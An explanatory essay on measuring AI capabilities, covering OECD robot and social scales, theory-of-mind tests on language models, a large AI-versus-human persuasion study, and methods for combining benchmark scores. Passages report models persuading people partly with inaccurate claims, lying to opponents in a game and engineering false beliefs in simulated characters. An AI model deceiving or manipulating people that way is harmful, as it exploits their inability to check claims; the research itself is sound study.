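The OECD has two scales for robots. The manipulation scale covers handling objects, and its levels depend on the movements required, the objects' shape and material, the amount of clutter and the time allowed. The robotic intelligence scale covers the ability to carry out whole jobs, including how vague the instructions can be and how much the robot has to deal with people.

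| Level | Object manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from known positions into cases | Robot vacuum cleaners |
| 2 | Picking up toy blocks from a table and putting them in a container | Carrying supplies around a hospital, picking fruit |
| 3 | Setting a table for a meal | Both transport and cleaning in a hospital |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
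| 5 | Helping a person get dressed | Assisting a disabled person at home |

The OECD rated the best robots at level 2 on both scales. Factory arms were good at specific, well-defined tasks but had trouble with fragile or irregular objects and with objects in unpredictable positions. Delivery robots could navigate areas that were already mapped but coped badly with people and unexpected changes.

The toy blocks illustrate Moravec's paradox. In the planning puzzle Blocksworld, "unstack A from B" is a single step that always works, and the best language models can now produce very long sequences of such steps. A robot doing this on a real table has to find block A, choose a grip, use enough force to lift it without knocking B over, and notice if the block slips.

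The OECD's ratings are too old to be a good guide to the best robots of 2026. A company's video is weak evidence for updating them because it shows a single performance. A robot that folds one shirt on an empty table may fail with a different shirt or a cluttered table, and the OECD's levels depend largely on how much variation a robot can handle. To reach level 3, a robot must pick out the right object in moderate clutter and handle awkward materials, such as shiny or slippery ones. A convincing report would give the number of attempts and failures with objects and rooms the robot had not encountered before.

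Object manipulation has few standard tests. The OECD found 11 benchmarks, all of which include tasks at the lower levels, but none covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively. A robot could therefore reach level 4 before there is an agreed way to show it.

The top levels also require more than physical skill. Level 5 for manipulation requires a robot to recognise and refuse tasks that are beyond it. Level 5 for robotic intelligence also requires it to refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral rules. This is a propensity rather than an ability, so a robot that could do everything a skilled carer does would still fall short of the top level if it would also help a burglar.

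### A false-belief question step by step

The most common test of theory of mind is a short story in which one character has a false belief. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) discusses a version that the psychologist Michal Kosinski had given to language models. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home, not knowing what happened while he was out. The test question is where John will look for the cat.

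| Event | Where the cat is | Where John thinks it is | Where Mark thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| John puts the cat in the basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| John leaves | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Mark moves the cat | Box | Basket | Box |
| John comes home | Box | Basket | Box |

John will look in the basket. To reach this answer by reasoning, the test-taker has to keep the second and third columns separate and update John's belief only when John could have learned something. A young child who tracks only the cat will say "the box".

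OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 98%. From results like this, Kosinski concluded that the best models of the time performed about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that people must either accept that these models have theory of mind or reconsider the tests psychologists use on children.

### Altered stories and a comparison with people

Ullman changed the stories in ways that should change the answer. In one version, the containers are transparent, so John can see the cat as soon as he comes in. GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that John thinks the cat is where he left it. In another version, Mark phones John beforehand to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 gave a 97% probability that John thinks the cat is in the old location. Ullman also asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark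 himself had moved the cat to the box.

The last error suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned a pattern from many similar stories, in which people look for things where they no longer are, and applied it to anyone the question mentioned. The model was also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. Ullman had to correct an early version of his paper because an accidental double space in a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" had changed one of the model's answers.

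Ullman doesn't think the model's successes should outweigh these failures. If a program answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, and an average score of 99% would hide that. He also rejects Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for children and still be weak evidence about a machine, which may reach the same answers by a very different method.

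*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test. The researchers ran each test in 15 separate conversations per model and gave it to about 50 people. Four of the tests were publicly available, so they wrote new questions for those in case the originals were in the models' training data. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs, where almost everyone got full marks. It did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about things like lies and misunderstandings, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

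In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Its low score therefore reflected a tendency not to commit to the inference rather than an inability to make it. Llama 2 beat people on the original test, but further questions suggested that it simply tended to say that characters didn't know things.

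Strachan and colleagues also tried Ullman's altered stories on 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people failed half of the alterations too. Ullman had assumed that these changes wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. He may still be right about GPT-3.5, given its answer about Mark, but failing an altered story is not enough to show that someone lacks the ability. Some of the changes also require physical knowledge, such as what a person can see through glass, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with understanding minds.

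### Results since 2025

Newer models are less easily misled. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests models on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because recent models might have been trained on his paper. Reasoning models consistently handled changes to the stories and the wording better than other models did. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new form of social reasoning.

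*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a small version of Qwen3, generally did no better than their ordinary counterparts. But their results on one benchmark improved greatly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so at least some of the failures came from the format. The benefit of written reasoning probably depends on the model and the test, and neither paper is a good basis for a general rule.

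The traditional tests have also become too easy. Tong and colleagues found that most questions of existing types were answered correctly by nearly all the models they tested, while their new types of question were considerably harder. GPT-5.1 scored over 80% overall. This score may be slightly inflated, because GPT-5.1 helped write the questions, and the researchers revised or discarded some on which its answers differed from those of human annotators.

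The 22 models did much better on questions about emotions and desires, where most scores were between 80% and 95%, than on questions about what people perceive. The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox only partly fits this result, because reading emotions is also an ancient skill. The difference may have more to do with training text. Novels and advice columns discuss feelings at length, but writers seldom explain which side of an object another person can see.

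Some recent tests require a system to act on what others believe. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game in which characters enter and leave a room while objects move between containers. One character will have to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can do nothing, or can tell someone something or ask a question, either of which loses half a point. Suppose the player's teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves, and another character then replaces the ball with a banana. If the teammate has to say what is in the box, telling them about the banana gains the team half a point overall. If the teammate saw the swap, telling them wastes half a point.

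Ackerman tested 28 models on a game. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some of the newest matched people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising when their own information was out of date and they needed to ask. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect at everything. Only ten people, recruited from AI alignment discussion groups, played the game, and Ackerman uses their results mainly to show that it is clear and can be played well.

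*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can create specified beliefs in simulated characters. Six models were each given control over characters and objects in a simulated building. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model can send both of them there, take Liam out and then move Ava elsewhere. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, though its results varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. The human standard was fairly demanding because Slater and colleagues had excluded people who failed two simple practice tasks.

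Models and people were both better at producing true beliefs in a character than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for AI safety. But they also explain that producing a false belief is harder, because it requires controlling what the character doesn't see. The gap therefore needn't reflect any reluctance to deceive.

Two other results suggest that models do more than repeat familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play economic games against opponents of varying sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how deeply it reasoned about its opponent's thinking, and did better than the human participants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. A simple statistical method could identify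 from this activity both what the character believed and what was actually true, so the models represented the two separately. This doesn't prove that they used the information to choose their answers.

Even so, many individual successes could have simpler explanations. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend following the example of animal researchers, who have spent decades devising experiments to rule out explanations such as learned associations, and who rely on many kinds of evidence together. By that standard, the case for the best models is much stronger than in 2023, because they now succeed in games and simulations as well as on questions about stories.

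### The OECD's statement that AI lacks theory of mind

In June 2025 the OECD wrote that "AI lacks theory of mind" and so cannot infer social intentions. It rated GPT-4o at level 2 of 5 for social interaction. Strachan and colleagues had already reported that the older GPT-4 could recognise hints, irony and deception in stories about as well as people or better.

The level 2 rating is easier to defend than the statement. The OECD's scale has seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting, covering whether the system has a body, remembers past encounters and has a distinct identity. The other four are social skills, namely communication, dealing with emotions, perceiving social signals and solving social problems. The OECD credited GPT-4o with strong social memory but marked it down because it had no body or sense of identity and was limited in perceiving social signals. Having a body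 or a sense of identity has little to do with working out what someone else believes.

The other system that the OECD placed at level 2 is Sony's robot dog, AIBO. The OECD says AIBO is worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems but has a body and a basic identity. A text-only model that answered every question about beliefs and intentions correctly would still have trouble reaching level 3, which requires reading body language and mimicking how groups interact.

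The emphasis on lasting relationships is more relevant to social understanding. Friends learn over months which jokes hurt and when silence means anger. The tests described above all use short stories, games or simulations, so they are poor evidence about this kind of knowledge. The OECD also mentions badly timed interruptions and generic reassurances, which a system might produce even if it could pass every false-belief test. Researchers could study the role of lasting relationships separately from that of a body. They could have a system without a body exchange text messages with the same people for several months, have it predict how each would react to some piece of news, and compare its predictions with those of human pen friends.

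But the need for a body or a long relationship cannot explain the OECD's flat statement that AI lacks theory of mind. The same document says that some socially interactive programs can solve problems that require basic social reasoning. If theory of mind means the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, the statement was too strong when it was published, and the results of 2026 make it even harder to defend. A fairer claim would be that AI systems were unreliable at using this ability in live social situations.

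### Persuasion

A system that understands people may also be able to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, each target rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell targets whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the persuader's effect is how much further the targets' views moved than the control group's.

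The human persuaders came from five groups, most of them with substantial cash incentives.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
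| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models had an effect of about 13 points. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. The AI's lead over coached debaters in the table is based only on AI conversations from the same experiment, and the comparable lead over debaters before coaching is 6.0.

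Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims had larger effects on average, but this is a correlation across only 13 groups, and other differences between them may have contributed.

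The results are therefore weaker evidence of social understanding than they first appear, because an advantage that disappears when the AI has to write at human speed probably doesn't come from reading people better. The rules may also have held people back a little, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Still, the slowed-down AI matched some of the world's best debaters.

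In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children. The targets could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Both effects mostly faded within months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the targets again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

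The findings are limited in how far they apply for other reasons too. The targets were paid to take part, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may react differently. Everyone talked to a stranger by text, so a friend, or a good salesperson in the same room, might do better than the people in this study. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote.

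### Why persuasion is not proof of manipulation

Persuasion is manipulation only if it bypasses or exploits people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, which doesn't show how the persuader changed them. A canvasser might raise the same amount by accurately explaining what a donation buys as by inventing a story about a dying child. In the political experiments, the AI was instructed to provide information, and people who change their minds because they learned relevant facts are using their judgement.

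Some findings are still worrying. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. False claims can mislead without manipulation, as when an honest person repeats a mistake. But a system that persuaded people with claims it had reason to think were false would be exploiting their inability to check. The models' accuracy varied widely, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

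The AI's fast replies might also bypass people's judgement by giving them no time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible. Views adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, so the researchers checked for faster fading in the follow-up survey. They found that the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders. This counts against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, though not decisively, because both effects had nearly gone by then.

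Ackerman's game provides more direct evidence that models can deceive. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes gave up half a point to lie to an opponent. The rules reward this, as poker rewards bluffing, so it is weaker evidence of what the models would do elsewhere.

Persuasion experiments would test manipulation better if, after the conversation, researchers told participants which of the persuader's claims were false and what techniques it had used, then asked for their opinion again. People who had been convinced by sound arguments would have little reason to change back. If most of the change in opinion disappeared, the persuader had probably been relying on participants' mistakes.

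## How marks on separate abilities are combined

The tests described so far each cover one ability, or at most a few, and report their results as percentages, levels or minutes. Judging a whole system means combining these results, and the outcome depends heavily on the rule used. For example, on one published set of marks, GPT-5 gets 57% with one kind of average and zero with another.

### The arithmetic of the AGI Score

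Hendrycks and colleagues add up a system's marks out of ten in their ten domains, which they weight equally to reward breadth.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
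| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scores 30 points more than GPT-4, and 19 of those points come from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. It does no better on speed, memory storage or memory retrieval.

The effect of equal weights depends on how the list divides the mind into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, where GPT-5 is weak. If those three were averaged into a single domain, GPT-5 would score 65%. Leaving out speed, which depends partly on hardware, gives 54 points out of 90, or 60%. Counting memory storage twice, on the grounds that a system without it can't build on its experience, gives 57 out of 110, or about 52%.

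All of these choices are defensible, so a difference of a few points between two systems with different strengths means little. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is more reliable because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain and would score higher under almost any weights.

### Averages that penalise weaknesses

In an ordinary average, strengths make up for weaknesses. GPT-5's ten for mathematics and its zero for memory storage count the same as two fives. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could therefore look general while completely lacking an essential ability. He proposes using the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

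*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) ÷ *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here the *x*'s are the marks and *n* is the number of marks. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a lower *p* penalises uneven marks more. For marks of 9 and 1, the ordinary average is 5. At *p* = 0.5, the formula takes the square roots, 3 and 1, averages them to get 2, and squares that to get 4. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the square root of 9 × 1, or 3. At *p* = −1, the result is 1.8. Two marks of 5 would give 5 at every value of *p*.

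The generalized mean of GPT-5's ten marks is 57% when the exponent *p* is 1, which gives the ordinary average, and 49% when *p* is 0.5. The geometric mean is zero because the marks are multiplied together and one of them is zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero, so this measure shows no progress between the two models.

Fourati deals with this by averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He calls the outcome a coherence-based measure, and reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave in an earlier version of their paper.)

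| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage counted twice | 25% | 52% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |
| Three memory domains merged into one | 29% | 65% |
| Generalised mean, *p* = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati also replaces each zero with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That figure depends more on the replacement than on GPT-5's abilities. A thousandth would have given about 31%, and a trillionth about 4%. The coherence-based measure depends less on this choice and would still be about 22% with an exact zero.

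However, the coherence-based measure is very sensitive to the first point in a domain where the system had scored zero. If graders gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, the ordinary average would rise by one percentage point, while the coherence-based measure would roughly double, to nearly 50%. Graders could easily disagree about that point for a system that saves notes between conversations. Fourati simulates a rise from zero to three points and treats the large gain as informative, because it shows which weakness limits the system most. But this sensitivity also means that one disputed judgement can outweigh everything else on the list.

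The measure also produces some surprising rankings. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would score about 38%, slightly less than a system with four out of ten in every domain.

Whether that ranking makes sense depends on how many abilities each task needs. If each task needs only one, the ordinary average is a fair guide to how many tasks a system can do, and the system with nine full marks is far more useful. If every task needs all ten, a system with one zero can't do any of them, and even 38% is too high. Real work presumably falls in between, so choosing a rule requires evidence about which abilities particular tasks need.

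Fourati's evidence is weak. He points out that a score of 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the roughly 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. For GPT-4 he uses a different benchmark, on which it scored about 6%. A percentage on one set of puzzles need not equal a percentage on a list of ten domains, and with only one comparison per model, the close match could be a coincidence.

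The two sides disagree less about AGI than you might think from these numbers, because under either rule a system scores 100% only if it has full marks in every domain. They disagree about how to describe systems that fall short.

### Percentiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose ability profiles that have a percentile for each of the ten faculties and no total. A reader can therefore see a weakness that a total would hide.

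Testers still have to combine results within each faculty, since each faculty needs several tasks. The paper doesn't prescribe a method, but suggests either a simple aggregate or a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty.

The paper also interprets any profile that falls below the human median on even one faculty as showing significant weaknesses. This puts a system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 49th on the tenth in the same category as one at the 10th percentile on all ten. The description is a reasonable warning about the first system, but a reader who saw only the category would miss most of the difference between the two.

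Percentiles exaggerate some differences and conceal others. If nearly everyone gets between 95% and 98% on an easy test of perception, a system that gets 94% will be close to the bottom, although it makes only slightly more mistakes. At the top of the scale, a system that just beats the best person in the sample gets the same percentile as one that is a thousand times faster.

It is unclear whether anyone has scored 2026 models on either scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores only up to GPT-5, which came out in 2025, and the profiles in DeepMind's paper describe three hypothetical systems. A full profile would also require better tests of several faculties.

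### Whether the abilities go together in machines

People's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, which is the main justification for combining them into a single number. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and applying factor analysis.

The simplest version is a one-factor model, in which a system's score on any test depends on a single general level plus something specific to the test. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.8 means the factor accounts for 64% of the variation. The average of these shares over all the tests is the "variance explained".

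In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and "language modeling", meaning skill at predicting the next piece of a text. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which was too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample.

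The best evidence that these abilities are separate comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. But the three-factor statistical model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found much the same three factors.

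Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors matching headings in CHC theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

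Ilić and Gignac's choice of tests may partly explain why the general factor was so strong. Nine of the 12 tests used questions from one benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so a model that handled its format well would have had an advantage on all nine. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow range may have inflated the factor. They also leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or only "achievement", meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training.

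Two studies from 2026 also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis that finds the combination of test scores with the most variation.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
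| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6%, by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one component |

The studies differ in their methods as well as their tests, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable. The first study probably found more factors partly because it included direct tests of next-word prediction, which neither Ilić and Gignac nor Krakauer used.

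Researchers also draw different conclusions from a strong factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) takes it partly as a sign that popular benchmarks duplicate one another, and offers new tests of more basic abilities. Other researchers might take the same result as evidence of general ability. Researchers could settle the matter by adding tests as different as possible from the existing ones and checking whether the factor remains.

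Models can have unbalanced abilities even if there is a very strong general factor. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on mathematics and 10, 5 and 0 on long-term memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet all three models are bad at remembering. If all three scored zero on memory, the weakness wouldn't show up in the correlations at all. GPT-5's uneven marks are therefore compatible with all four studies.

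### Related models and training compute

Factor analysis normally treats each test-taker as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for most people who take a test, but language models are often variants of one another, because developers take an existing base model, train it a little more and publish it under a new name.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates in several steps. In the last step, they dropped models with similar names and the same number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. They got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so near-duplicates probably don't explain the general factor.

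But two models with quite different names can share a base model. If the 591 models came from only 20 base models, for example, the study would have been closer to testing 20 subjects than 591. If one base model was better than the others at everything, all the models built from it would share that advantage, and the correlations would look much more certain than they were. Repeating the analysis with one model per base model would be a better check.

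Krakauer reduced this problem by using major releases from six developers, but only 19 of those releases had results on all five benchmarks. He also points out that the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text and that each was designed to improve on earlier ones.

Another objection is that the shared factor may come from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company that can afford more compute can train a larger model on more text, which tends to improve many abilities at once. Scores would then rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

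Ilić and Gignac's figures allow a rough estimate of how much model size explains the correlations between tests. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Two tests with the average loading of 0.81 on this factor would correlate at 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, through the factor. If size affects scores only through the factor, each test would correlate with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or about 0.44. Holding size constant would then reduce the correlation between the tests from 0.66 to about 0.57, so size seems to explain only a small part of that correlation. However, compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on, which Ilić and Gignac did not know for enough models.

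Krakauer removed the effect of release date, a stand-in for everything that improved over time, including compute. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern again remained. But companies often release large and small models at about the same time, so removing the effect of release date still leaves many differences in compute.

Compute therefore probably accounts for some of the shared factor, but these studies cannot show how much. Researchers could find out by training a set of models with equal compute but different data and designs. If some of those models were still better than others at nearly everything, compute could not explain the difference.

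The cause of the correlations between test scores matters mostly for predicting what happens when developers change their methods. As long as they improve models by adding compute, models that score high on some tests will tend to score high on others, whatever the cause. If compute is the only thing connecting the abilities, a developer who trains a model intensively on mathematics should expect little improvement in other abilities, and the correlations would weaken as more developers specialised.

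Krakauer argues that this weakening has begun. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, and with so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he instead added the models to the sample one by one, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance.

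He also reports that most correlations between benchmarks turned negative after he removed the first component, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because removing the component itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, as these did, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. An above-average remainder on one benchmark must then be offset by below-average remainders elsewhere, which gives an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not any model has specialised.

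### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model's general capability, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. This relies on the fact that scores tend to rise together. An ordinary average wouldn't work, because few models have scores on all the same benchmarks. Developers stop using old benchmarks once the best models get nearly everything right, and nobody goes back to test every old model on new benchmarks.

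Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution borrowed from educational testing, called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *a* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, looking for the values that best fit the known scores.

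Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 90% on it. B also scores 50% on a new benchmark, where model C scores 90%. If *a* is 0.2 for both benchmarks, moving from 50% to 90% takes about 11 points of capability. If A is at 120, then B is at 131 and C is at 142. The index can compare A with C, although they never took the same test, because B took both. If B's result on either benchmark is misleading, the comparison between A and C will be wrong.

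Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index uses 41 benchmarks, including GSM8K, ARC-AGI and METR's time horizons. Some of the older results come from the developers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes zero and 62.5% becomes 50%.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his with the freezing and boiling points of water. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead, but calling it 15% more capable would be meaningless because the scale has no natural zero.

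*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. The method uses no information about release dates or compute, so this trend comes from the scores. It is less clear whether equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements in capability, since the size of a step depends on the formula.

Some evidence suggests that the index is consistent with other measures. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, uses the index to measure gaps in capability between models. It repeated two of its main analyses with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with another index, and the direction of both results stayed the same. This is only a modest check, because two scales can put the same group of models ahead and still rank many individual models differently.

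The index can reflect only what its benchmarks test. *Frontier Lag* sorts them into coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, in which a system carries out a series of actions. None of these groups is devoted to hearing, lasting memory or object manipulation, so a system could reach a very high value without any of these abilities. Unlike the AGI Score, the index wouldn't show a zero for the missing abilities.

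It also assumes that a benchmark which is harder for one test-taker is harder for all of them, apart from chance. This is roughly true for language models, but not when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. An ordinary adult might solve simple visual puzzles that a model can't, then fail graduate-level physics questions that the model answers easily. On a single scale, that adult would have to be both above and below the model. To address this, the post gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, which brings the index closer to an ability profile.

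## How ability profiles are used to predict performance on tasks and jobs

A total score can rank AI systems, but an employer needs to know whether a system will do a particular task well. Several research groups try to predict this from ability profiles. They rate how much of each ability the task demands and how much the system has, and they predict failure if the system has too little of any ability the task needs.

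This method is attractive because it could predict performance on tasks nobody has tested. A benchmark average is little help even for predicting performance on the benchmark's own questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Used as a prediction, that score gives the model the same chance of solving an easy AIME problem as a very hard one.

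### Eighteen scales for rating a question

Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared in books or online. "Volume" depends on how long a competent person would need to finish. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take more mathematical ability. A separate figure, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

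The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples of it. A false-belief story about a moved object might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and five people rated a sample as a check. The people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final agreed ratings averaged 0.86. GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the levels much as people do, although no one can say what the correct ratings are.

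To measure one of a system's abilities, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that don't demand any other ability at a higher level. They fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each level, which normally falls as the demand rises. The system's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of about 3,800 natural science questions right, and its ability was 4.3. It should therefore correctly answer about half the questions at level 4.3 and a larger share of the easier ones. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

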